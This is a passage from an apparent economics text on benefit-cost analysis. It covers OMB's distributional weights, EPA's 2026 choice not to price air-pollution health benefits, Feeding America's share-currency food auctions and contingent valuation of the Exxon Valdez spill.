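Dworkin's objection seems right about wealth as an end in itself. Posner's partial answer was that people can consent in advance to rules that raise total wealth if they expect to gain from them over time. Motorists might all prefer a cheaper system of accident liability, for instance, since any of them could end up on either side of a claim. But Derek doesn't expect to gain in this way. The objection doesn't defeat everyday benefit-cost analysis, which relies only on the weaker claim that dollars track wellbeing reasonably well. That claim is easier to defend for a rule whose costs and benefits fall on people with similar incomes than for one that takes from the poor and gives to the rich.

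### The 2023 weights

In November 2023 OMB gave agencies a way to correct for differences in income. They could multiply each income group's gains and losses by a distributional weight:

weight = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−ε)

Here ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, or how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. OMB set it at 1.4, so a 1 percent rise in income cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 1.4 percent. In the logarithmic model, ε is 1. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights, but those that did also had to report the usual unweighted total.

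Take a rule that is worth $100 to a household at half the median income and costs $200 to a household at twice the median. Unweighted, it loses $100 and fails the Kaldor–Hicks test. With ε at 1.4, the poorer household's weight is 0.5^(−1.4), or 2.64, and the richer household's is 2^(−1.4), or 0.38. The benefit then counts as $264 and the cost as $76, for a gain of about $188. The result depends heavily on ε:

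| ε | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | −$100 |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 0.66 | +$20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +$100 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | +$188 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | +$350 |

The rule breaks even when ε is 0.5. Anyone who thinks the marginal utility of money falls faster than that should favour the rule over doing nothing, provided they want to maximise total wellbeing and the households are otherwise alike. If the richer household instead gains $200 and the poorer one loses $100, the unweighted total is a gain of $100, but the weighted total with ε at 1.4 is a loss of $188.

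OMB told agencies not to weight the VSL again, reasoning that a uniform VSL already includes the adjustment. This follows from the VSL formula if L is the same for everyone. A person's own VSL is then proportional to 1 ÷ v′(w), and since the weight is proportional to v′(w), multiplying the two gives the same figure for rich and poor.

Instead of using weights, an organiser can give bidders an artificial currency, so that their bids do not depend on their wealth. An American network of food banks does this, giving more of the currency to food banks with greater need. A regulator cannot easily do the same with an entire population.

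### What the critics of weighting said

Viscusi, who peer-reviewed a draft of the guidance, objected to the weights on several grounds, starting with who had chosen them. On this view, economists can estimate what a policy does to steelworkers or dairy farmers but have no special expertise in deciding whose welfare should count for more. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the proposed weights. The usual reply, which OMB made in the circular, is that an unweighted total also rests on a judgement about whose welfare should count for more. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the unweighted total is neutral, but it does not settle which officials should choose the weights. Viscusi's complaint on that point is reasonable, since the formula appeared in a footnote and most readers could not have guessed what it implied.

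With a median household income of $75,000, OMB's figure of 1.4 implied that a dollar counts as $4.70 for a household on $25,000, about 10 cents for one on $400,000 and under 3 cents for one on $1 million. Viscusi also complained that nobody could reproduce this figure, since OMB drew on six kinds of evidence without clearly explaining how it combined them. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) cites a recent meta-analysis that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0. The exact figure is therefore open to dispute, but the estimates are well above zero, the value that unweighted analysis implicitly uses.

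The extreme weights are harder to defend. Acland worries that effects on very poor people could outweigh effects on everyone else, and limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5. Acland acknowledges that these limits are arbitrary, but economists know little about the marginal utility of money at very low and very high incomes, so limiting the weights seems better than extending the curve to those incomes.

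Viscusi's most telling example is a hypothetical household with an income of $25,000 that owns a house worth $25,000. A weighted analysis would value the house at $116,400 and could justify spending $100,000 on flood defences to save it. Both the owners and the taxpayers would prefer a $70,000 cash payment from the taxpayers to the owners instead. This is again the argument for using taxes and transfers, and it succeeds whenever somebody can actually make the payment.

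Hemel criticizes OMB for counting the benefits of redistribution but not its effect on incentives. Hemel takes no side on whether agencies should use weights, and proposes a correction that tax economists already use. Suppose that a tax, or a rule that works like one, raises the effective rate on income from 30 to 31 percent. People then keep 69 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of about 1.4 percent. If reported income falls by a quarter of that percentage, someone who earns $100,000 will report about $357 less and pay about $107 less in tax. The change was meant to move $1,000, so it wastes about 11 cents of every dollar it was meant to move.

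A loss of that size would not overturn the worked example, although the loss could be larger at higher tax rates. It also lets us compare the rule with a tax. If the government took $200 from the richer household and lost 11 percent in the process, the poorer household would receive about $179 in cash instead of a rule worth $100. The weighted gain would be nearly $400, more than twice what the rule achieves. A government that could choose either should choose the tax. An agency deciding whether to issue the rule can't pass a tax, so its alternative is usually to do nothing. The weights help with that choice by showing whether the poorer household's gain is large enough to justify the waste.

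The remaining dispute is about deaths. OMB's reason for leaving the VSL unweighted holds only if a person's VSL rises by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Viscusi points out that most American wage studies find a rise of about 0.5 to 0.7 percent. If the true figure is 0.6, someone at twice the median income has a VSL about 1.5 times the median person's, and a weight of 0.38 would reduce it to 57 percent of the median person's. Consistent weighting would then value a rich person's safety below a poor person's, and a uniform VSL would not be the neutral result that OMB described. Viscusi also favours a uniform VSL, but because he thinks public spending should treat everyone's life alike. This is a better justification than OMB's because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate, though it means accepting that fairness can sometimes override what people would pay.

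Agencies had little time to try the weights. Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, for the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. The Trump administration rescinded the circular in early 2025. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the month as January, while Dudley's *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) gives it as February. Robinson noted in May 2025 that a companion circular on federal spending, which contained the same formula, was still in force.

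### When EPA stopped pricing cleaner air

In January 2026, EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. NOx helps form ozone and fine particles. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put dollar values on the health benefits of reducing ozone or fine particles. According to Resources for the Future, those benefits have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades.

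EPA gave uncertainty as its reason. It wrote that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", particularly now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further cuts are harder to measure. It also criticised its use of one national average benefit for each ton of pollution, since a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. EPA said it would keep counting emissions and would resume pricing the benefits once it was confident enough in the modelling.

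The rule is much weaker than the version EPA proposed in 2024. The proposal's health figures come from a petition by Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups asking EPA to reconsider, and the proposal's cost comes from Utility Dive, a trade publication.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in NOx in 2032 | −2,659 tons | −296 to −15 tons |
| Net cost to industry | $166 million | saving of $34 million to $87 million |
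| Health benefits | $107 million to $505 million | described in words |

The dollar figures use different discount rates, so they are only roughly comparable. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* gives a higher upper estimate for the proposal's health benefits, $670 million.

EPA's analysis includes asthma, bronchitis and premature death among the effects of these pollutants, but its summary table lists only costs and avoided costs. EPA describes the rule as cost saving on that basis. Newsday quoted EPA's press secretary as telling reporters that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", and quoted Viscusi as calling it "unprecedented" to assign zero value to expected lives saved.

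Resources for the Future answered each of EPA's reasons. EPA had long published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central estimates, and expert panels had repeatedly reviewed its methods. Studies continue to find harm from particles below the national standard, so meeting the standard does not make air safe. EPA also kept putting dollar figures on costs, even though they are uncertain too. This last point seems decisive against the policy as EPA stated it. Uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range, and if it were a reason to publish nothing, it would apply to costs as well as benefits. EPA's criticism of national averages is stronger, but it supports modelling where the pollution goes rather than leaving the benefits unpriced.

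### Whether unpriced benefits count as zero

EPA's own figures allow a rough test of how much the missing row matters. The savings come from one part of the rule, which lets certain large, efficient turbines emit more NOx than the less efficient ones companies would otherwise build. Net of their higher purchase price, these turbines save $53 million to $106 million at a 3 percent discount rate, depending on how many companies install. EPA counts 30 years of their fuel savings, but its emissions table stops in 2032.

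Assuming the extra emissions also continue for 30 years and are discounted at the same rate, this part of the rule has a net benefit only if a ton of NOx does less than about $11,000 of harm. The 2024 proposal would have prevented about 8,800 tons by 2032, with health benefits of roughly $12,000 to $57,000 a ton. At those values, the health harm from the looser standard is worth more than the savings, narrowly at the low end and by a factor of about five at the high end. The estimate is crude and relies on the kind of average that EPA distrusts, but it suggests that pricing the health effects could have turned this part of the rule from a net benefit into a net cost.

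The effect may be larger elsewhere. In September 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which would also have reduced ordinary air pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published that November, puts the lost health benefits at more than double EPA's estimated savings.

Leaving out a price can also make it impossible to compare two harms. The equipment that removes most NOx releases some ammonia, which helps to form fine particles, and EPA cited this as a reason against requiring the equipment more widely. According to the petition, the final rule means 178 fewer tons of ammonia in 2032 than the proposal, and at least 2,363 more tons of NOx. Without a common measure of harm, nobody can tell which difference matters more. EPA had priced both in 2024 and found that the NOx reductions were worth far more. Expected deaths would also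 have worked as a common measure.

There is some evidence that officials can take unpriced benefits seriously. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told GBH that courts have not required the agency to weigh benefits in any particular way, and that some of its rules on hazardous pollutants assess health effects without dollar values. Robinson observes that analyses of many major rules have lacked reasonably complete estimates and that some quantified no benefits, but the rules still went ahead. In the same GBH report, the law professor Richard Revesz claims only that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

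The turbine rule fits that claim, but it doesn't prove that the missing price caused the weaker standard. EPA's 2024 estimates were already public, and the administration wanted to reduce costs to industry, so it may have chosen the weaker rule first and found the health figures inconvenient. The case is better evidence of how the omission affected the total. Once EPA reported a net cost that left out health, health counted as zero in that number, whatever officials believed. An official can still read the pages on asthma and decide that the total is misleading. An AI system trained to maximise the total would have no reason to take asthma into account, unless its designers included health in the objective or set a limit that the system could not breach for a higher total.

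Pricing everything would not solve the problem either. OMB's 2023 guidance advised against trying to capture the full value of dignity, civil rights or indigenous cultures through willingness to pay, because they may matter beyond what they add to anyone's welfare. For effects that an agency cannot or should not price, OMB recommended a prominent table beside the dollar figures and, where useful, a break-even calculation like the one above. Such a calculation can be useful even when estimates are uncertain. An official who doubts every estimate of the harm from a ton of NOx can still judge whether the harm is likely to exceed $11,000.

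## Food banks that bid with an equal-budget currency

A regulator that wants a poor household's dollar to count for more has to multiply it by a distributional weight, and people then argue about the weight. Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, created a separate currency instead. Since July 2005, its network of more than 200 regional food banks has bid for donated food in "shares", which the charity hands out according to need. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the system, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Prendergast has also written much of the research on how well the system works, so the method behind each result deserves a close look.

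### Why the queue failed

Feeding America used to rank food banks in a queue by how much food each had received relative to its Goal Factor, a measure of need that depends mainly on the number of poor people in its area. When a company offered a truckload of surplus food, the food bank at the head of the queue had four to six hours to accept it, and had to pay for the trucking. A food bank that refused still lost its place, because donors who heard too many refusals might stop calling. According to Altmann's *Choice by Design*, Feeding America could offer each load to only about ten food banks before it had to return the load to the donor.

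The queue worked very well by its own standard, because a food bank with 1 percent more need got 1.01 percent more pounds of food. But a pound of crisps counted the same as a pound of peanut butter, and Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what food banks received and knew little about the rest. The Idaho food bank kept getting offers of potatoes when it already had a warehouse full.

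Asking food banks what they wanted would not have helped much, because everyone would have asked for a truckload of macaroni cheese, as Prendergast writes in the Chicago Booth essay *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*. Charging dollars would have forced them to choose, but food banks in the neediest areas may be the worst placed to raise money, as Prendergast (2016) explains in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. Their low bids would then have reflected poor fundraising. Even a market without dollars met resistance. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan and sat on the design committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Arnold later became one of the system's keenest users.

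### How the shares circulate

Budgets are equal per client, after an adjustment for poverty, so a food bank that serves twice as many poor people gets twice as many shares. Food banks cannot spend shares outside the system or exchange them for dollars. They submit sealed bids for truckloads twice a day on weekdays, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Feeding America posts the loads at least two hours beforehand, so a food bank with few staff is not at a disadvantage to one that can monitor the listings all day.

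At midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2 percent of the network's total Goal Factor receives 200 that night, whether it spent 1,000 or nothing. A food bank that buys food therefore passes purchasing power to the rest of the network. Feeding America also adds shares when the supply of food grows. This keeps prices fairly steady, and food banks can look up past prices to decide what to bid.

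A food bank can save shares indefinitely, but it gets no new ones once it holds 200,000. Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow enough shares, interest-free, for one expensive load, and they repay the loan with at least half of their nightly shares. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 percent of winning bids used this credit. Small food banks can also bid jointly and split a truckload. A food bank can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares for food that nobody wants, which means it receives shares for taking the load.

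### Two food banks with the same budget

To see what the bids add, suppose two food banks, Valley and Ridge, serve equal numbers of equally poor people, so each has 120 shares. They can divide four truckloads of cereal and ten of fresh produce between them, all of the same weight. A load of cereal is worth 10 units of benefit to either food bank. Farmers near Valley have already filled its fridges, so more produce would rot there. Ridge has no such donors and has room for all ten loads, each worth 3 units. Bidding across the network has settled at 40 shares for a load of cereal and 8 for a load of produce.

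| | Valley | Ridge | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pounds | 2 cereal, 5 produce (20 units) | 2 cereal, 5 produce (35 units) | 55 |
| Bidding | 3 cereal (30 units) | 1 cereal, 10 produce (40 units) | 70 |

Both food banks are better off in the second row, although it looks very unfair when measured in pounds, since Ridge gets 11 loads and Valley gets 3. An official could not have found this allocation from the prices alone. If the official counted cereal as five times as valuable as produce, three loads of cereal would be worth the same as one of cereal and ten of produce, but the official would not know which food bank should get which. Valley's refusal to bid on produce provides that information.

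### What Hayek's argument explains

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the central difficulty in running an economy is that no one person has all the relevant facts. Many of these facts are local and soon out of date, such as which warehouse is full this week. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know which of the two happened.

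Feeding America's committee faced this difficulty when it wanted to help food banks that had few local donors. It considered identifying them from statistics such as the presence of large food producers nearby, but staff and directors kept thinking of exceptions, including food banks near a major distributor that were still short of food. With the auctions, nobody had to identify these food banks. Valley can stop bidding on produce when its fridges are full and start again if the local harvest fails.

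Hayek was defending markets in which people mostly spend what they earn, but his argument about knowledge doesn't seem to depend on that. Relative prices are informative because a bidder has to give up one thing to get another, and a budget of shares forces that choice just as a budget of dollars does. A central office can estimate the number of poor people in each area reasonably well from public statistics, so Feeding America could set the budgets itself and rely on the food banks' knowledge to divide up the food.

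The argument that prices encourage production applies less well here. Mining companies can earn more by producing more tin when its price rises, but a company that donates cereal gets no shares. Feeding America's staff have to notice that cereal attracts high bids and ask donors for it. Food banks do earn shares when they sell their own surplus through the auctions, but this added only about 12 million pounds of food a year, out of more than 300 million.

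### What the bids showed

Prendergast averaged the prices from 64,570 auctions between 2005 and 2011. Per pound, cereal, nappies and pasta sold for more than three times as much as the median product, and fresh produce sold for 7.7 percent as much. By these averages, a food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. A regression in the 2016 draft that adjusts for the date and the buyer but leaves out negative prices gives 143 pounds instead of 49.

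A low winning bid does not show that the winner values the food little. Produce was available almost every day and needed refrigerated trucks, so most food banks ignored distant loads. A nearby food bank that badly wanted lettuce could therefore win it with a tiny bid. The Produce News' *Industry Viewpoint* reports that Feeding America has run a separate online marketplace for surplus produce since 2021.

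Once food banks could choose, their purchases diverged a great deal. Over the whole period, a quarter of them got less than half as many pounds as the queue would have given them, and another quarter got at least twice as many. To see who chose what, Prendergast split food into cheaper and more expensive types, and split food banks by which type they favoured. If every food bank had spent all its shares, the average amounts would have been as follows, in millions of pounds a year:

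| | Cheaper food | More expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks that favoured cheaper food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

The food banks that favoured expensive food tended to have plenty from other sources, and they left many of their shares unspent. This lowered prices, and the other food banks got 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than they had under the queue. Equal budgets therefore moved food towards the food banks with less, even though the committee had failed to find a formula for doing so.

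### How much the change was worth

The supply of food also rose. In the first seven months, food banks bought 192 million pounds through the auctions, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. The supply had been fairly constant before, so the timing suggests that the auctions caused at least some of the increase. Donors may have given more because most loads now leave their warehouses within 12 hours, whereas some used to sit there for three days. But Prendergast had no comparison group, and he acknowledges that some of this food would have reached poor people by another route. Feeding America also had no records of what kinds of food it received before 2005, so it's possible that the average quality fell.

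Putting a value on better matching requires a model. The one in the 2016 draft assumes that each extra pound of cheap food is worth a little less than the one before. The average gain per client from letting food banks choose is then

gain = ½ × γ × (variance of cheap food per client)

where γ is the rate at which extra cheap food loses value. The further food banks move from an equal split when they are free to, the more the equal split must have been costing them, and the cost rises with the square of the distance. On this basis the draft puts the gain at 8.89 percent of the best achievable value of all the food in the network, equivalent to about 260 million extra pounds a year. Only two months earlier, Prendergast's September 2016 draft of the same paper had put it at 1.5 to 5.5 percent, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the details of the model.

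The final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Chicago Booth's essay, which gives an earlier estimate of $70 million, explains how to convert bids in an invented currency into dollars. An extra mile of trucking costs about 80 cents, so if a food bank bids 100 shares less for an identical load 500 miles further away, 100 shares are worth about $400 to it.

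That exchange rate is uncertain, so the percentages are more trustworthy than the dollar figures. Altmann reports that Prendergast found that winning bids fall by about 0.16 shares a mile, which makes a share worth $5. Altmann's own model, which also accounts for losing bids and loads that food banks ignored, gives an average of 39 shares a mile, or about 2 cents a share. Altmann also estimates that food is worth more shares, so the dollar totals may differ by less than the exchange rates do.

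Altmann's study is the best check on Prendergast's results, because it uses later data and a different method. It covers 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 and leaves out produce. Altmann had no direct data on how much food each food bank had in stock, but could infer it from changes in bidding. For example, after a food bank won one type of food, it became about 35 percent less likely to bid on that type in the following days. Altmann then simulated the old queue with the same food banks. Going back to it would have harmed the food banks as much as losing 105 of the 320 tons that the auctions distributed each day. On average, about 88 percent of food banks were better off with the auctions.

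Only 36 percent of that gain came from sending each load to the food bank that bid most for it. Offering a day's loads together, so that food banks could compare them, accounted for 48 percent, and offering each load to every food bank accounted for 16 percent. The margins of error are wide, and Altmann could not simulate a system that offered loads together without bids. Still, some of the gain came from showing food banks more options, so it should not all be credited to better information about how strongly they wanted things.

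### What equal budgets leave undecided

Like any WTP, a bid in shares also depends on what else the bidder could do with the currency, and a food bank whose shelves are already full can do less with it. Prendergast proves that equal shares per client can produce the most efficient allocation, but the proof assumes that some scarce foods, such as cereal, are worth the same per extra pound to every food bank, however much it already has. This assumption serves the same purpose as quasi-linear utility, because it makes a share that can buy cereal worth the same to every food bank.

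Altmann estimates that the value of an extra share varies by a factor of four across food banks. To get this figure, Altmann assumes that the unexplained part of what food banks will pay varies equally widely for each one. Normalising labellers' values relies on a similar assumption. Equal shares are therefore easier to defend as a fair rule than as an exact measure of benefit. One advantage they have over normalisation is that a food bank with little need can save its shares and leave the food to others.

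Somebody also has to choose the budgets, which can't be determined from the bids. Suppose Feeding America decided that Valley's clients were in greater need and gave Valley 160 shares and Ridge 80. At the same prices, Valley would buy all four loads of cereal and Ridge all ten of produce. The total benefit would still be 70 units, with 40 now going to Valley and 30 to Ridge. Neither allocation wastes food, and choosing between them requires a view about what each group of clients is owed.

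The system was still in use in November 2025, when Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank through a day's bidding. It won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares. It also wanted baby formula, which was scarce because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually supply it, but a New York food bank won the load for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. The price is good evidence that formula was scarce, but not that babies in New York needed it more, since a food bank's budget depends on how many poor people it serves.

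Food banks place the bids on behalf of the people who eat the food. Prendergast notes that clients often value fizzy drinks highly, yet drinks sold for about 12 percent of the median price, because they are heavy to transport and have little nutritional value. A food bank may be right to put nutrition ahead of its clients' tastes, but its bids are then evidence of what it thinks is good for them. According to the Chicago Booth essay, some richer food banks have also largely stopped bidding, because discount stores now buy much of the surplus that companies used to donate, and the quality of what remains has fallen.

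Food also suits this kind of market unusually well. More than a million pounds of food arrive each day, and food banks expect to go on bidding for years, so a food bank that loses an auction today can save its shares for a similar load next week. The market would suit kidneys less well, because saving doesn't help a patient who needs one now, and clean air less well, because residents of the same city can't each buy a different amount.

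For shared decisions of that sort, Glen Weyl and other economists have proposed quadratic voting. Everyone gets the same number of credits, and casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so ten votes take 100. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last, people have a reason to spread their votes according to how much they care about each issue. The main weakness is that voters can gain by colluding. Suppose Ana cares only about a park and Ben only about a library, and each has 100 credits. If they vote independently, each project gets 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14 votes, although neither person cares any more than before.

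## Valuing the damage of the Exxon Valdez oil spill

Nobody bids for an unspoiled coastline the way a food bank bids for cereal, so there is no record of what people would give for it. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska, at that time the largest tanker spill in US waters. Alaska sued Exxon and wanted to include the loss to Americans who would never visit the Sound, so it hired six researchers to find out what the public would pay to prevent another such spill. They estimated $2.8 billion, and economists still disagree about whether such figures measure anything.

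### Why market data missed the loss

Economists can estimate some of the damage from market data. A fishing fleet's loss is roughly the missing catch multiplied by the price of fish, and a motel's loss is the difference between its income in a normal season and in a bad one. Visitors' losses are harder to estimate, but economists can infer them from how far people travel to a place and how often they go. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) cites an estimate of about $4 million for the recreation lost in Prince William Sound.

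Passive use value is the value people place on something they will never use or visit. Someone in Ohio may care a great deal whether sea otters survive in Alaska, but buy the same groceries and take the same holidays either way. No one could use purchase records to distinguish this person from a neighbour who doesn't care at all. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for such losses, which made the lack of data a practical problem.

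Contingent valuation is a stated preference method that uses a survey to try to measure passive use value. Interviewers describe a policy and what it would cost, then ask whether the respondent would support it. The method gets its name because the answers are contingent on the description. Economists generally accept that only stated preferences can measure passive use value.

### What Alaska's interviewers asked

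Carson, Mitchell and colleagues reported the results to Alaska's attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992) and later published them with newer statistics in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). The team spent 18 months on the questionnaire and ran four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the country and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75 percent.

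Each interview took about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent almost half of that explaining the situation with maps, photographs and tables. They said that another spill as bad as the first was almost certain within ten years unless the government acted. They also said that two Coast Guard ships could escort every tanker through the Sound and contain any spill, until all tankers had double hulls. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the escorts, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

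Wherever they had a choice, the researchers preferred the option likely to give a lower figure. They showed no pictures of oiled birds. Interviewers said scientists estimated that the spill had killed 75,000 to 150,000 birds, but added that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction and that scientists expected numbers to recover within three to five years. Just before the vote, interviewers read out some reasons for voting no, such as having better uses for the money.

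The interviewer then asked how the respondent would vote if the programme cost their household a particular amount. The researchers assigned the amount at random:

| One-time tax | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

People who voted yes then heard a higher amount, and everyone else heard a lower one. Someone who accepts $30 and rejects $60 has a WTP between the two. The researchers used these ranges to estimate a median WTP of about $30 per household. They think the second question lowered this estimate, because people who have accepted one price may suspect waste when they hear a higher one.

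### From votes to a national total

The 1992 report multiplied a median of $31 by roughly 90 million English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion. The median is the right figure for predicting a vote, since about half of households would accept a tax of that size. But calculating the total that households would pay requires multiplying the number of households by the mean instead.

The mean is higher and much less certain. In their 2003 article, Carson and colleagues put it at $53.60 or more, which implies a total of at least $4.9 billion. One fitted curve gives $79, or $7.2 billion. About 9 percent of households would apparently have paid more than $250, and they account for $22 of the $53.60. A Kaldor–Hicks test would use the mean and so depend heavily on these households. Using the median limits their influence but ignores how strongly they feel.

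Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon before any court could rule on the survey. Exxon paid $1 billion in damages and restitution, and had already spent over $2 billion on clean-up and restoration. Carson points out that the total is close to the survey's figure. This is weak evidence that the figure was right, because most of the money went on removing oil and repairing damage, not on compensating people who lived far from the spill.

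### Whether the answers depend on what is at stake

The best-known evidence against contingent valuation comes from a study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for measures to stop birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, all three groups offered about the same amount. In an earlier study, Daniel Kahneman found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

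When people would pay about the same amount to save many birds as to save a few, economists call it insensitivity to scope. One explanation is that people are paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which depends little on how many birds they save. If so, an answer of $30 is evidence that someone approves of the cause, but it doesn't measure the value of a particular stretch of coast.

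Carson replies that the bird study gave people a reason to treat the three programmes alike. They heard both the number of birds and the share of the population it represented, which was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". A hundredfold difference in birds therefore looked like a small difference in risk to the species. When Michael Hanemann, one of the Alaska researchers, repeated the study with 1 percent and 10 percent of the population, people offered considerably more to save the larger share. This seems a good answer to the original study, although it suggests that respondents cared about the species and not much about the number of individual birds.

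The Alaska survey had not compared programmes of different sizes, so members of the same team did so in California. Their survey, reported in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996), described the harm that DDT and other chemicals on the seabed were doing to wildlife. One group of respondents could vote to restore two species of fish ten years early, and another could vote to restore the same fish, plus bald eagles and peregrine falcons, 45 years early. The estimated mean willingness to pay was at least $34 for the smaller programme and at least $63 for the larger one.

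The difference is far too large to be chance, and it refutes the claim that such surveys can never detect scope. By 1997 Carson had counted 30 comparisons in which people offered more for the larger programme. But these tests mostly show that the answers change in the right direction, not by the right amount. Nobody knows how much more four species and 45 years should be worth than two species and ten years, so a doubling could be about right or far too small.

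In a stricter test, one group values a first programme, a second group values another programme on the assumption that it already has the first, and a third group values both together. The first two amounts should add up to the third. In their 1994 article *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Hausman said they knew of no survey that had passed consistency tests like this one. Carson objects that the second group has to imagine having received and paid for something that doesn't exist. Students have also failed the test with coffee and pizza, which they buy all the time. That makes failure weaker evidence against surveys in particular, but it doesn't make the separate values safe to add. An agency that valued ten oil spills in ten separate surveys could still get a total that nobody would pay.

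### Whether people would really pay

Nobody who voted for the escort ships had to pay for them. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and they usually expect it to push answers up. In 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for oil spill claims, asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge the method. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) described several studies that compared hypothetical answers with real payments. In Norway, people said they would pay considerably more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, more people agreed to donate towards keeping water in two rivers when the donation was hypothetical, although those who agreed offered similar amounts in both cases.

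Later estimates of the bias vary with the kind of study. Carson cites a review of experiments in which the typical hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. Carson and colleagues also compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as travel to fishing sites, and found that the survey values were 11 percent lower on average. Surveys also give somewhat lower values of a statistical life than wage studies do. This is reassuring about surveys in general, but passive use value can't be checked this way because it leaves no trace in behaviour. The closest real check is a public ballot, and Carson reports that the few surveys that closely matched a ballot proposition predicted the vote well.

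The form of the question affects whether respondents have a reason to exaggerate. Someone asked about a voluntary donation does, since a promising survey may launch a campaign that other people will fund. Someone asked to name their maximum can make a point by giving a large number without having to pay it. Respondents given a single yes-or-no vote on a compulsory tax gain nothing by exaggerating, because they should want the programme to pass only if it is worth more to them than the tax. This holds only if they believe that the government might act on the results. Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe a shift among researchers towards treating that belief as the important issue. Given these incentives, the AI labellers who wrote down the most they would pay for a better answer were using one of the less reliable formats. Arrow and colleagues expected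 answers to such open-ended questions to be "erratic and biased".

The panel gave the method qualified approval, concluding that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", which judges and juries would weigh alongside other evidence. It recommended that researchers interview a random sample in person, ask how people would vote on a tax, remind them of other things they could do with the money, and choose the option that gives the lower figure when in doubt. Researchers would also have to show that people's answers varied with the scale of the damage. The Alaska survey had already done most of this, but it had not tested for the effect of scale.

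Its results were also stable. When another organisation repeated the survey with different households in 1993, the lower-bound mean was $52.81, compared with $52.80 in 1991. Letting people vote by secret ballot made no significant difference, so they were probably not just trying to please the interviewer. But stable results can still be inaccurate, because two samples can share the same bias.

Two decades of further research did not settle the argument. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method hopeless and suggested that respondents often invent their answers on the spot. On this view, a survey estimate is worse than no number and should have no weight in public decisions. Carson replied in the same journal issue that leaving out passive use value amounts to setting it at zero, which is surely wrong. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*,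 answered Hausman without claiming to have vindicated the method, and Whitehead (2024) was still defending it in a dispute about the adding-up test.

Carson is right about an analyst who adds up only the priced losses, but a court has other options. Hausman suggests that trustees estimate the cost of restoring the habitat. Carson says this works for small spills, where someone can replace what was lost nearby, but no longer reflects what the public cares about when the damage is large. In an extreme case, prairie in Nebraska might make up for wetlands in San Francisco Bay under a formula for equivalent habitat. The evidence seems good enough to show that millions of households cared about the Sound and would have accepted a modest tax to protect it. It is much weaker support for a value of $2.8 billion rather than, say, $1 billion or $7 billion.

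### Why giving something up can cost more

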